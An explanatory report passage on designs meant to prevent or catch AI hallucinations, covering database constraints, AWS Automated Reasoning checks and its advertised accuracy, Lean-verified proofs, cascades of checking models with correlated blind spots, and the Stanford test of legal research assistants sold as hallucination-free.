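The database runs the query, and code prints the result, 6. If the database software and display code work correctly, that number is exactly what the records give for that query at that moment. The answer can still be wrong if the model writes the wrong query. If it leaves out the last condition, the result may include the row from the superseded handbook. If it writes `service_year = 2`, the newcomer gets the figure for longer-serving staff.

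Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Third Restructuring of Software Form*, propose dividing the whole screen this way. Code takes account balances, contract amounts and medical warnings directly from stored records, and the model supplies only layout and wording that can safely vary.

A calculator works similarly. The model writes an expression and code evaluates it, so the result is correct for that expression. Suppose the company pays 80 percent of base salary during leave, and an employee with a base salary of 900 a week takes six weeks. The expression 6 × 900 × 0.8 gives 4,320. If the model enters 1,000 instead of 900 because it included a bonus, the calculator correctly evaluates the new expression and returns 4,800, which is 480 more than the employee should receive.

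Lin and colleagues tested both kinds of tool on a scheduling problem with three jobs and three machines. They asked the model Qwen-Plus 20 times for a schedule. All 20 schedules assigned some machine to two jobs at once, and the database rejected every one because its rules forbid this. They then told the model to use a solver, a conventional program that computes the best schedule. In all ten trials, the model used the solver and reported the correct finishing time.

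A model that has copied the solver's number correctly ten times may still copy it wrong the next time. Only code that prints the solver's output directly can guarantee that users see the same number.

Rejecting invalid entries can leave a schedule incomplete. In another of their experiments, they simulated an unreliable planner that had to place 200 operations on ten machines, and disturbed up to 30 percent of its choices. The stored schedule never broke a rule, but at 30 percent the database rejected 45 operations, which would have left the factory with no plan for almost a quarter of its work.

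They also argue for putting such rules in the database instead of the application code. When they left the capacity check out of the application code, overloaded schedules were accepted, while a database with its own capacity rule rejected them. The comparison is somewhat lopsided, since leaving the rule out of the database would also let overloaded schedules through. The database's advantage is that every change passes through it, so engineers have to get the rule right in only one place.

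### Answers approved in advance

The design that matched "whats the symbol 4 gold" to a stored entry also works with longer answers, if people write and approve each one. The code can then guarantee that a person approved every sentence on the screen. Unlike a passage cut from a handbook, such an answer can be written to include the conditions under which it applies: "In your first year of service, you are entitled to six weeks of parental leave."

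The user has to trust the people who approve the answers and keep them up to date. The model may still select an answer meant for someone in a different situation, and it needs an option for questions that no answer fits. The list also grows quickly. If leave depends on two lengths of service, twelve countries and whether someone works part-time, that one topic needs 48 answers. Engineers can write templates and fill in the figures from a database, but then someone has to approve the rules for combining the templates and figures.

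### Rules translated into logic

Copying and lookup are not enough when an answer follows from several rules at once. For such cases Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, sells a product called Automated Reasoning checks. An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, explain it with the admission rules of a park:

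- Admission is $50, or 75 percent of that in the low season.
- Seniors get a 40 percent discount, but every discounted ticket carries a $10 processing fee.
- Visitors can pay up to half of the fee with credits. A credit is worth $1 and costs 60 cents, and anyone who uses credits gets a discount of at most 25 percent.
- A 10 percent tax applies to whatever the visitor spends.

A senior asks whether $35.40 is enough to get in during the low season, and a chatbot wrongly answers no. It is too little without credits, because $37.50 less 40 percent, plus the $10 fee, comes to $32.50, or $35.75 with tax. With 15 credits, the discount falls to 25 percent and the price before tax rises to $38.125. But the credits cost $9 and cover $15 of that price, so the senior spends $32.125, or about $35.34 with tax. Two of Anthropic's models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1, judged the chatbot's answer correct.

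The AWS product handles the question in three steps:

1. Before launch, a language model translates the policy document into variables, such as "is it the low season", and logical rules that connect them. Staff can inspect, test and correct the result, called the policy model, M.
2. When the chatbot drafts an answer, language models translate the question and answer into premises, P, and a conclusion, C. Here P is that the visitor is a senior, the season is low and the budget is $35.40, and C is that the visitor can't enter.
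3. A logic solver, which is a conventional program, determines how C relates to M and P.

The solver returns "valid" if

M ∧ P ⊨ C

which means that C is true in every situation that satisfies both the rules and the premises. It returns "invalid" if C is false in all of them. In the park example it found the case with credits, so it returned "satisfiable", meaning that the answer could be true or false depending on facts nobody had given.

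If the solver is correct, a result of "valid" guarantees that the conclusion follows from the formal rules and premises. It guarantees that the chatbot's sentence follows from the written policy only if both translations are also right. According to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, the product reports its findings but doesn't block anything, so the customer's code has to block the answers that fail.

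### What "up to 99%" measures

AWS put its best-known figure in the title of its launch post, *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025). A notice from the same month, *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), gives the figure as "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) uses almost the same words, along with "provable assurance". AWS does not define the figure in any of these announcements.

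Taken literally, accuracy at detecting correct responses would be the share of correct answers that the product approves, which statisticians call recall. In the test that An and colleagues report, recall was 14.9 percent. The result above 99 percent was for a different quantity, which they call soundness:

soundness = 1 − (wrong approvals / all decisions)

The researchers ran 563 question-and-answer pairs about written policies three times each, for 1,689 decisions. The answer was correct in 1,131 of these and faulty in the other 558. The table compares the product with some alternatives, including LINC, an older research system that also translates text into logic. The shares of wrong approvals in the last column are calculated from the counts.

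| Method | Correct answers approved | Faulty answers approved | Soundness | Recall | Faulty, as a share of approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, three translations that must agree | 169 | 10 | 99.4% | 14.9% | 5.6% |
| AWS, one translation | 317 | 27 | 98.4% | 28.0% | 7.8% |
| Three language-model judges that must agree | 366 | 30 | 98.2% | 32.4% | 7.6% |
| LINC | 75 | 1 | 99.9% | 6.6% | 1.3% |
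| A program that approves nothing | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0% | none |

AWS advertised the figure before Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025) first posted their paper in November 2025, so it may have taken the figure from another test. But soundness is the only measure in this table on which the product reaches 99 percent. The product's accuracy in the usual sense, the share of all decisions that were right, was 42.4 percent.

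An and colleagues chose soundness as their measure because their customers, who run chatbots with thousands of conversations a day, want to know how likely any one request is to end in a wrong approval. The researchers acknowledge that soundness rewards abstention, so they also report recall. When an answer fails the check, the application can still revise it or pass the question to a member of staff.

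The relevant figure for someone who receives an approved answer is in the last column, where the product does modestly better than three language-model judges. The 5.6 percent also depends on the share of faulty answers in the test, which was set at a third. If a tenth of a chatbot's drafts were faulty and the product performed as it did in the test, about 1.3 percent of its approvals would be wrong. The researchers made most of the faulty answers mechanically, for example by deleting a condition, and caution that a model's natural errors may look different.

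The policy models in this test came straight from the automatic translation. In a separate case study, staff spent several hours correcting the policy model for the refund rules of the airline Ryanair. Before the corrections, the product approved 11 of 44 correct answers and 2 of 18 faulty ones. Afterwards it approved 20 of the correct answers and none of the faulty ones. But 62 tests are too few to show that wrong approvals are rare. The staff had also used some of the tests while making the corrections, and only about a third were new to the system.

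Feedback from the solver can recover some of the lost coverage. On policies from six businesses, a model used this feedback to revise its failed answers and raised the share of approved answers from 9 to 46 percent in three rounds. Each revision also gives a faulty answer another chance to pass. On 14 questions that couldn't be answered from the documents, the product approved one answer after up to ten rounds, while the other methods approved between 9 and 14.

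### Why translation is the weak step

The solver does ordinary mathematics. The product's errors come mainly from the earlier steps, where a language model interprets a sentence.

The formal rules may lack a variable that matters. The AWS documentation gives the example of a student who claims to be allowed to submit homework late "because I have a fake doctor's note". If the policy has a variable for whether the student has a note but none for whether the note is genuine, the claim can be classified as valid.

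Errors can also arise when a document states an exception far from the rule it limits. The Ryanair policy begins with a general rule that passengers who didn't take a flight that operated get no refund, and it lists exceptions later, including one for passengers whom the airline refused to board. The automatic translation turned both the general rule and this exception into unconditional rules. These contradicted each other, so the product reported a correct answer about denied boarding as "impossible".

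Sometimes the text itself is ambiguous. The same policy offers a refund if departure is delayed by at least five hours, but it's unclear whether this applies to someone who flew anyway, so only the airline can say which formula is right.

The solver can also miss a false premise. Suppose the employee, who has worked there for eight months, asks about parental leave without saying so, and the chatbot answers, "Since you have been here for two years, you get sixteen weeks." The translation treats the two years as a premise and the sixteen weeks as a conclusion. That conclusion follows from the premise and the rules, so the solver returns "valid", even though the chatbot invented the two years. The solver would reject the invented premise only if it contradicted the rules or something else in the conversation.

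AWS tries to catch mistranslations by having three language models translate each answer separately. The solver then tests whether the translations mean the same thing, and by default all three must agree. This reduced wrong approvals from 27 to 10 but roughly halved recall. It also can't detect a mistake that all three models make.

*Safe Autoformalization* (Acar and Goldweber, 2026), also from AWS, shows how easily agreement among translations can mislead. One example is the rule "All requests to the payment service must be authenticated." A model may translate this as requiring any valid credentials, or as requiring a protocol in which both computers present certificates. Stricter translations add a signed token or an approved network address. A solver can rank these formulas by strictness, but it can't determine which one the company meant. In five of 20 cases that experts had assessed,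 the formula that most translations agreed on was unsafe, meaning that it permitted something the original rule forbade.

Their remedy starts from a strict formula that satisfies the rule and loosens it one step at a time. At each step, a language model judges whether the newly permitted cases comply with the original sentence. If it wrongly rejects them, the company's rule is stricter than necessary but safe. A violation can get through only if the model wrongly accepts them. The method was safe in all 20 cases, but the researchers confirmed three unsafe results in a further 152 and regard that as a minimum. The method makes translation errors rarer and mostly harmless, but it still depends on a language model's judgement.

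### Proofs checked in Lean

In mathematics, ordinary code can verify an entire argument. Lean is a programming language in which people write both theorems and proofs. de Moura (2026), in *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI*, describes Lean's central safeguard as a small trusted kernel, which checks proofs. Other programs can check the same proofs independently.

The start-up Harmonic launched Aristotle in July 2025 as "the only AI model built from the ground up to be hallucination-free". In *Powering the Future of MSI with Inaugural $300,000 Donation to Lean FRO*, the company writes that Aristotle relies on Lean to verify its responses and "eliminate hallucinations". TechBriefly's *This startup claims it has solved AI hallucination problem* (2025) limits the claim to answers to mathematical reasoning questions.

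*Aristotle* (Harmonic Team, 2025) describes a system with three main parts. One searches for proofs in Lean, one reasons in ordinary language and turns promising intermediate steps into Lean, and one solves geometry problems. The system performed at gold-medal level on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. However many false steps its models produce along the way, Lean's kernel rejects any proof that contains one.

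If Lean's kernel accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms. This is a much stronger guarantee than a high score from a second model, since it doesn't depend on how the proof was produced or how plausible it looks. When OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, about 45 percent came with Lean code. OpenAI has since retracted three of the papers because of a sign error, and none of those three came with Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean.

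Lean's guarantee depends on its kernel, and the developers have had to fix bugs in it. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about sequences of whole numbers, which Lean accepted because of a bug. The developers released a fix within an hour of receiving the bug report, according to their account, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The release notes of Lean (2026) describe the flaw as exploitable by a malicious program and add that an independent checker called nanoda didn't share it. In September, the developers fixed three more such flaws, found by AI testing, and added further safeguards. Running a proof through a second checker protects against most such errors, and the proofs that mathematicians rely on don't exploit them.

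### Whether Lean proved the right statement

A checked proof is correct, but it proves the statement in the Lean file, which may not be the one the user had in mind. Fermat's Last Theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. The Xena post gives a short attempt to state it in Lean that covers all natural numbers, which in Lean include zero. That version is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

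This mistake would be noticed, because nobody can prove a false statement. The harmful mistakes leave a statement true but easier to prove than the intended one, so the proof passes and nothing looks wrong.

Something similar happened with problem 124 on a list of open questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In November 2025 Aristotle found a proof within hours. In *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, a discussion among Lean users started by Nguyễn (2025), Kevin Buzzard asked that someone who knew the problem first confirm that the formal statement was correct. Boris Alexeev, a mathematician at Harmonic, believed that it faithfully expressed the conjecture as written. But Mindplex's *Harmonic's AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao as saying that Erdős had left out a key hypothesis when writing the problem down, which made it a consequence of a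 known result. Aristotle's proof was sound, and the translation was apparently accurate too, but no software could have corrected the difference between what Erdős wrote and what he meant.

In other cases the formal part covers less than the text beside it. OpenAI supplied Lean code for 290 of its results, and for about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. According to the Xena post, OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who sees a paper with checked code could easily assume that the check covers the main result.

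A Lean expert can usually compare a short statement with its informal version quickly, but some statements depend on thousands of lines of definitions. The company Axiom announced a checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics. According to the Xena post, the definitions that matter to the statement take up about 5,600 lines of AI-generated code. The post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases in the classification. The best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it.

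How much this matters to a user of Aristotle depends on how they use it. *Mapping Uncharted Symmetries* (2026), a combinatorics study, distinguishes two modes. In the first, the researchers wrote all the formal statements themselves and left the proofs to Aristotle. In the second, they supplied an informal text, and Aristotle translated it into Lean. The kernel checked the proofs equally well in both modes, but in the second, someone also had to read the definitions and statements Aristotle had written.

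A sound verifier can guarantee the proof of a formal statement, but not that a model correctly translated the request into that statement. *Position* (2026), which argues for systems that pair a learned proposer with a conventional verifier, holds that such a system keeps its certification even if a model does the translating, because the verifier at the end is still sound. It argues that learned judges accept too many errors to take that role. The lecture notes *Lecture 6 — Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* warn that a machine-checked result "can still certify the wrong theorem". Checking the translation means reading one statement, which is usually far less work than checking a long argument.

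Harmonic has claimed that formal verification eliminates the need for human review, according to The Decoder's *AI startup tackles bottleneck where people spend more time checking AI content*. That is reasonable for proofs of Olympiad problems, because experts can compare the few short formal statements with the original problems. But a student who asks a question in English and reads the answer in English depends on two translations, into Lean and back, and may be unable to read the Lean statement.

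### What no lookup can settle

All these designs compare part of an answer with something already in a form code can process, such as an index, a table or a set of axioms. Code can therefore establish that a source exists, the wording matches, the arithmetic is right or a conclusion follows. It can't establish from the same material that a passage answers the employee's question, that no other paragraph qualifies it, or that the handbook is accurate.

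Code can handle some of these matters if engineers store more information. If the company records when each handbook took effect, code can always select the current one. If the company links every exception to its rule, code can display the two together. These guarantees depend on someone recording the dates and links correctly. Relevance is harder to handle this way because employees ask questions in their own words.

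Checking an answer against a database also fails to catch inventions that contradict no record. Lin and colleagues call the database an "arbiter of consistency", not an "arbiter of fact". The shop's order system can reject "You have 30 days" when its records show a different limit, but it can't reject an invented reason for the limit.

A database whose rules require every refund to refer to an existing order will reject a refund for an order number that the model made up. But it will accept a new order that the model invents in the proper format, because a real new order wouldn't be in the records yet either.

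The equivalent rule for the chatbot's sentences is stricter and requires support for every claim. Code can enforce this rule if every sentence comes from a stored passage or an approved template, but not if the model writes its own explanation.

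## Can further checks catch the errors that remain?

When a model writes its own explanation, most developers have a second language model judge whether the source supports each sentence. That model may fail too, so some engineers add more checks.

### How a checking model works

Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, built a typical checker and measured its parts separately. It works in four steps:

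1. A detector, which is a model trained for this task, reads the answer together with the source passages and labels it clean or faulty. Clean answers go to the reader unchanged.
2. Code splits each faulty answer into claims.
3. Another model receives each claim with the source and must say whether the source supports it. The score is P(yes)/(P(yes) + P(no)), calculated from the probabilities that the model gives to the two words.
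4. Claims that score at least 0.5 stay. The application deletes each of the others, replaces it with text from the source, or has a model rewrite it.

The instructions for step 3 can be very strict. In *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026), GPT-6 Astra had to reject a claim if any important part was missing from the evidence or had the wrong number, date or name, and it was not allowed to use outside knowledge.

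In one of the Leiden team's examples, an answer correctly states that a woman could go to prison for 15 years but adds that police arrested her on March 26, which is not in the source. Deleting the claim also removes the correct prison term, whereas rewriting it gives "She could face 15 years in prison." Over 916 answers, deletion kept 64 percent of the text and rewriting kept 80 percent, but the three models that graded the results found unsupported content more often after rewriting than after deletion. Replacing a claim with a sentence from the source can also go wrong. In another case, the software replaced a claim about a restaurant's ambiance with a sentence about its confusing menu.

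An application can also withhold the whole answer. *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations through Domain-Grounded Tiered Retrieval* (Haque, Mehdi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that searches trusted sources, then the wider web, and apologises instead of answering if it still can't verify its draft. On four of the five tests, between 14 and 33 percent of the claims in its answers still lacked support, although the researchers attribute the highest figure partly to mismatched units and dates. The system ran on a small model, Llama 3.1 8B. It also accepted false premises. When asked about Lionel Messi's second World Cup win, which hadn't happened, it found reports of his 2022 win and confirmed the second.

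### Misses and false alarms

Researchers often rate a checker by its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims it accepts and the share of unsupported claims it rejects. In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) tested their company's checker on a benchmark of 29,320 claims that people had compared with source documents. The checker, which combines three models, scored 79.5 percent, level with the best single model on the public leaderboard. *HalluGuard* (2025) listed a score of 77.6 percent on the same benchmark for Qwen3-32B, a general-purpose model.

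The average doesn't show how many errors get through. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) reports misses and false alarms separately for TRIVIA+, a test with source texts of up to 94,000 characters. The table compares one of its results, for Claude Sonnet 3.5, with results from the other two teams. Some percentages are calculated from published counts or related measures.

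| Checker | Faulty text missed | Good text flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two fast commercial models, on single claims (Hobbs and Hinson) | about 33% | about 11% |
| Trained detector, on whole answers (Mulakkayala and colleagues) | 22% | 10% |
| General-purpose model, on single claims from flagged answers (Mulakkayala and colleagues) | 14% | 27% |
| General-purpose model, on whole answers (Chen and colleagues) | 18% | 29% |

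None of these checkers comes close to catching 95 percent of errors. Some of their apparent mistakes may come from wrong human labels, since a TRIVIA+ annotator working alone was right only about 77 percent of the time. Chen and colleagues therefore collected several votes on each answer.

Some kinds of error are also harder to catch than others. In *When Citations Mislead?*, Demir and Canbaz (2026) gave seven models the full text of New York court decisions and asked whether each decision supported a given claim. The best models reached 97 percent accuracy, but the models still accepted some unsupported claims. They were worse at spotting claims that the decision didn't address than claims that it contradicted. An invented reason for the shop's refund limit is a claim that the source doesn't address, while a wrong number of days contradicts the source.

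Checkers' results in one subject are a poor guide to their results in another. In *Delulu* (2026), checkers caught between 72 and 94 percent of hallucinations in computer code. In *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions* (2026), GPT models caught only 9.3 percent of the hallucinations in a mental-health chatbot's responses. Errors planted for a test can also be much easier to find than natural ones. Chen and colleagues tested a trained detector using a measure that combines misses and false alarms. It scored 0.996 out of 1 on errors that a model had produced on request, but 0.66 on TRIVIA+, whose errors arose naturally.

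False alarms become a bigger problem as the rest of the application improves. Suppose only one claim in 100 is unsupported, and a checker misses 14 percent of unsupported claims and flags 27 percent of supported ones. About 97 percent of its flags would be false alarms. Mulakkayala and colleagues' software edited 83.5 percent of the clean answers that its detector had wrongly flagged. A second checker can remove some false alarms. In *MAM-AI* (2026), a test of a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, the first checker flagged refusals and omissions as hallucinations, and the researchers had GPT-5 sort the flags.

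Further checks can still reduce hallucinations. *RAGTruth* (2024) describes using a hallucination detector to choose between answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. Choosing the answer with fewer flagged passages reduced the hallucination rate by 42.9 percent. Accepting only answers with no flagged passages reduced it by 51.0 percent, but left some questions without an acceptable answer.

Agreement between confident checkers also helps identify claims that are likely to be correct. In Hobbs and Hinson's test, the two fast models both accepted 5,911 claims with high confidence, and only 74 of these (1.3 percent) were wrong. An application that displayed only such claims would have discarded four fifths of the material. An answer containing ten of them would still have about a 12 percent chance of including a false one, assuming independent errors.

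### Six layers instead of one detector

Răduță and colleagues agree that one detector isn't enough. They point out that a checker with a 95 percent catch rate still passes one faulty answer in twenty, and that it may share the blind spots of the model it checks. In *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* they make the fullest case for treating the absence of hallucinations as a property of the whole system. Their design, HALO, which is meant to keep unmarked errors from the user, has six layers:

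1. The model answers from approved documents that a search has retrieved, instead of from memory.
2. A fixed program controls the order of steps and limits how often the model can call tools.
3. A second model scores how well the documents support the output, and ordinary code looks up extracted values in the source.
4. If the support is too weak, the system searches again, declines to answer or passes the case to a person.
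5. A log records every search, tool call and model output.
6. Monitoring software tracks quality over time, and the company tests any repair on old cases and then on a small share of live traffic.

The lookup in the third layer works well for figures. If an invoice shows €1,234.56 beside "Total Due:", that value scores 1.00. If the model swaps two digits and returns €1,243.56, the code can't find the number and the score falls to about 0.30. The system then sends the document to a person, regardless of the model's confidence.

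Employees of FlowX.AI, which sells this kind of software, wrote the paper, and their main example is an invented insurer with illustrative figures. Even in that example, the repaired system has a hallucination rate of 8 percent, and its correctness score of 0.88 is below the target of 0.90. The title claims more than the text, which says that "containment is not elimination" and that some errors will still escape.

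Răduță and colleagues measured parts of the third layer on 2,700 answers from *RAGTruth*. A simplified version of the lookup missed 16 percent of the faulty answers and flagged about 64 percent of the clean ones, a figure calculated from the published rates. It did better on text written from structured records, the task it was designed for. Model-based checkers were better overall at ranking faulty answers below clean ones. Averaging their scores with the lookup's gave no improvement, and the team concludes that averaging is the wrong way to combine the signals. Nobody has yet tested all six layers together.

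### Multiplying the misses

Răduță and colleagues say that HALO's escape rate is the product of the individual layers' misses. The escape rate is the share of all answers that contain an error which passes every check and reaches the user. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives the general formula for a single check:

P(wrong and accepted) = P(wrong) · P(accepted, given that it is wrong)

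With several checks, the last factor is the chance that all of them accept a wrong answer. This chance equals the product of their separate miss rates only if the checks miss errors independently. HALO's logging layer doesn't belong in the product, because logging an answer doesn't stop it from reaching the user.

Suppose 10 percent of an application's drafts are wrong. This is a realistic rate: Hobbs and Hinson cite a test of summaries from October 2026 in which the newest models from four leading companies had hallucination rates of 6.5 to 19.2 percent. A million drafts then include 100,000 wrong ones. If three independent checks each catch 95 percent of errors, the number that escape is

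100,000 · 0.05 · 0.05 · 0.05 = 12.5

If each check caught only 80 percent, which is closer to the measured rates, 800 would escape.

Now suppose that 2 percent of the errors are invisible to all three checks, and that each check catches 95 percent of the rest. The same three checks then perform as follows:

| Check | Wrong answers reaching it | Wrong answers it stops | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
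| First | 100,000 | 93,100 | 93% |
| Second | 6,900 | 4,655 | 67% |
| Third | 2,245 | 233 | 10% |

About 2,000 errors now escape, some 160 times as many as before. The third check is no worse than the first, but most of the errors that reach it are invisible to it. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) analyses this effect mathematically and calls the resulting limit a blind-spot ceiling. For N drafts with a share e of wrong ones, a share b of errors that every check misses, and k checks that each miss a share m of the rest, the number of escapes is

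N · e · (b + (1 − b) · mᵏ)

More checks make mᵏ smaller but leave b unchanged, so 2,000 errors would get through even with a hundred checks. More checks also reduce coverage. If each of the three checks independently rejects 10 percent of correct drafts, together they reject about 244,000 of the 900,000.

A company that relies on the product formula therefore needs to know b. Its checks can't measure b, because by definition they detect nothing wrong in these cases, so people have to examine answers that passed every check.

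### How often different models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. When one model checks another's wrong answer, it tends to mark the answer as correct if it would have given the same one.

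Later tests also found that different models tend to make the same errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3 percent, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) studied 18 models from six families and links stronger dependence between models to a greater tendency to endorse wrong answers. In that study, giving less weight to models that resemble one another worked better than majority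 voting.

Most of these tests measure what models believe or predict without a document to consult. A checker with the source in its prompt needs to read it accurately, so shared false beliefs may matter less. In a test closer to this situation, *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 checked whether other systems' work met written requirements. Their sets of errors overlapped by only 16.1 percent on research tasks and 20.6 percent on programming tasks.

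Those figures don't establish that the models' errors are independent. If overlap means the share of two models' combined errors that both make, independent checkers that are each wrong in 10 percent of cases would overlap by about 5 percent. At an error rate of 30 percent, they would overlap by about 18 percent. The result does suggest that a different model can help, and *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) supports this. Two reviews of the same kind found 42.7 percent of the known errors. Replacing one of them with a review by another model raised that to 56.7 percent, which still left 43.3 percent undetected.

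Checking models can miss the same error even when they aren't similar. If the search returns the superseded handbook, models from three different companies would all pass "sixteen weeks", because that is what the handbook says. Checking the handbook's date would catch this error, but having another model read the same passage wouldn't.

Another approach compares a model with itself. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* describes semantic entropy, for which software samples several answers, groups those with the same meaning and computes

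H = −Σ p_k log p_k

where p_k is the share of answers in group k. If four of five answers agree, H is about 0.50, which is a sign of doubt. If all five agree, H is zero, even if all five are wrong.

### A pilot that separates code from models

Ordinary code doesn't rely on what a model has learned, so adding it should reduce the number of shared blind spots. In *VReAct*, Afoud and Wu (2026) tried to measure how much each kind of check contributes. They adapted the V-model from software engineering, which pairs every stage of design with a test. Their system checks the request, the plan and each step separately. Every check begins with a "gate", written in ordinary code, and may continue with a "judge", a language model that receives only what the gate has passed. A controlling program enforces each rejection. When the retries run out, the system declines to answer and reports which check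 failed.

The pilot omitted the checks on how intermediate results fit together. It used five questions, each requiring four linked facts, and one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, in five configurations. Over 47 runs, the configurations without checks never produced an answer, because they kept searching until they hit a limit. The version with gates but no planning stage answered correctly in eight of ten runs and declined in the other two. The second round reproduced the first exactly, so this version in effect answered four of five questions.

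Afoud and Wu counted a correction whenever a rejection led to a different answer that then passed. Gates produced eight of the nine corrections at no extra model cost. They also made 24 of the 27 rejections, so one in three rejections led to a correction for both the gates and the judge. The judge's one correction began with an answer that was only a placeholder, and Afoud and Wu later wrote a three-line gate to catch such answers.

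Afoud and Wu note that the versions with gates also had separate controls that stopped the system from repeating the same action, and that these controls alone might explain why it finished. No configuration gave a confident wrong answer, so the pilot couldn't test whether the checks would catch one. The judges also ran on the same model whose work they were judging. Because there were so few runs, Afoud and Wu draw no statistical conclusions. In informal trials, larger models did give fluent but unsupported answers, and a judge rejected some that every gate had passed.

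### The claim of 100 percent elimination

In *100% Elimination of Hallucinations on RAGTruth for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo*, Wood and Forbes (2024), who work for the vendor Acurai, claim complete success without a chain of checkers. Their method changes the text the model receives. They theorize that all hallucinations occur because a model confuses two similar noun phrases. For example, when asked for facts about magnesium, GPT-3.5 Turbo listed properties that the supplied text gave for calcium. Their software therefore splits a question about the chemical and physical properties of both metals into four questions. It also rewrites the passages as short statements and sends the calcium questions with only the statements about calcium.

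Wood and Forbes judge answers by their faithfulness to the supplied passages, counting any deviation as a hallucination. They limit their claim to applications that give the model only factual text.

The sample consisted of 37 cases from *RAGTruth* in which GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 Turbo had originally contradicted the passages. It left out the benchmark's category of unsupported additions, a kind of error that Demir and Canbaz's models were worse at detecting. Wood and Forbes judged the new answers themselves and passed all 37. They had some reason not to rely on the benchmark's labels, since "late 18th century" was labeled in one case as contradicting "late 1700s", but nobody independent marked the answers. Their 95 percent confidence interval for the pass rate runs from 91 to 100 percent, so the result is compatible with failure in up to about one in eleven such cases.

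The design of the test also favours the method. The test used only cases in which the model had already failed, and running the unmodified model again might have corrected some of them by chance. Wood and Forbes don't describe such a comparison. They also didn't test questions that the models had answered correctly, where rewriting could introduce new errors. Each question came with only three passages, nearly all of them relevant, whereas an application may retrieve hundreds.

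Their example shows how rewriting can lose information. The original passage calls calcium a conductor of electricity "but a poor one" compared with most other metals. The rewritten version says only that calcium is a conductor of electricity. An answer that repeats this would pass their test because it contradicts nothing in the passage, but a reader choosing a material for a wire would not learn that most other metals conduct better.

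## What have tests of products sold as hallucination-free found?

Wood and Forbes graded their own company's product. Outside researchers have run a larger test on software for American lawyers. In 2023, courts began to catch lawyers supporting their arguments with court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which have long dominated legal research in the United States, soon released AI assistants that they advertised as a remedy.

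### What the vendors promised

LexisNexis opened its assistant, Lexis+ AI, to all American customers in October 2023. The company promised "hallucination-free" linked legal citations, according to LawSites' *LexisNexis Rolls Out Lexis+ AI for General Availability* (2023). By the following spring it was calling them "100% hallucination-free".

The start-up Casetext wrote that its assistant, CoCounsel, "does not make up facts" because it answered from reliable sources or not at all. Thomson Reuters, which bought Casetext in 2023, said that its own Westlaw assistant avoided hallucinations by relying on Westlaw's trusted content and on built-in checks. In February 2024 Mike Dahn, the head of Westlaw product management, said on a podcast that retrieval reduces hallucinations "to nearly zero".

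In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) collected these statements and found that no vendor had published clear evidence for them. Most of them worked at Stanford University, and their test became known as the Stanford study. They released the paper's first version in spring 2024 and the journal version a year later.

### The Stanford study

The researchers assembled 202 questions in four groups and registered them publicly before the test, so they couldn't choose questions based on which ones had produced errors.

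| Group | Questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| General legal research | 80 | Should a court grant an airline's motion to dismiss a suit over a fatal plane crash? |
| Specific to a place or time | 70 | In the Sixth Circuit, must an employer accommodate a disability that makes commuting difficult? |
| False premise | 22 | Find a case showing that a pedestrian commits theft by absorbing sunlight meant for solar panels. |
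| Factual recall | 30 | Who wrote the majority opinion in a named case? |

They pasted each question into the products by hand, since the vendors restrict automated access, and then graded every answer themselves. The graders first decided whether the answer was correct. A single false statement made it incorrect, but a true answer to only part of the question passed. They then checked the citations in each correct answer. If the question is whether the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage, the possible grades are:

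- "Yes", citing *Obergefell v. Hodges*, which established the right, is correct and grounded.
- "Yes", citing *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning, is correct but misgrounded.
- "Yes", with no citation, is correct but ungrounded.
- "No" is incorrect.

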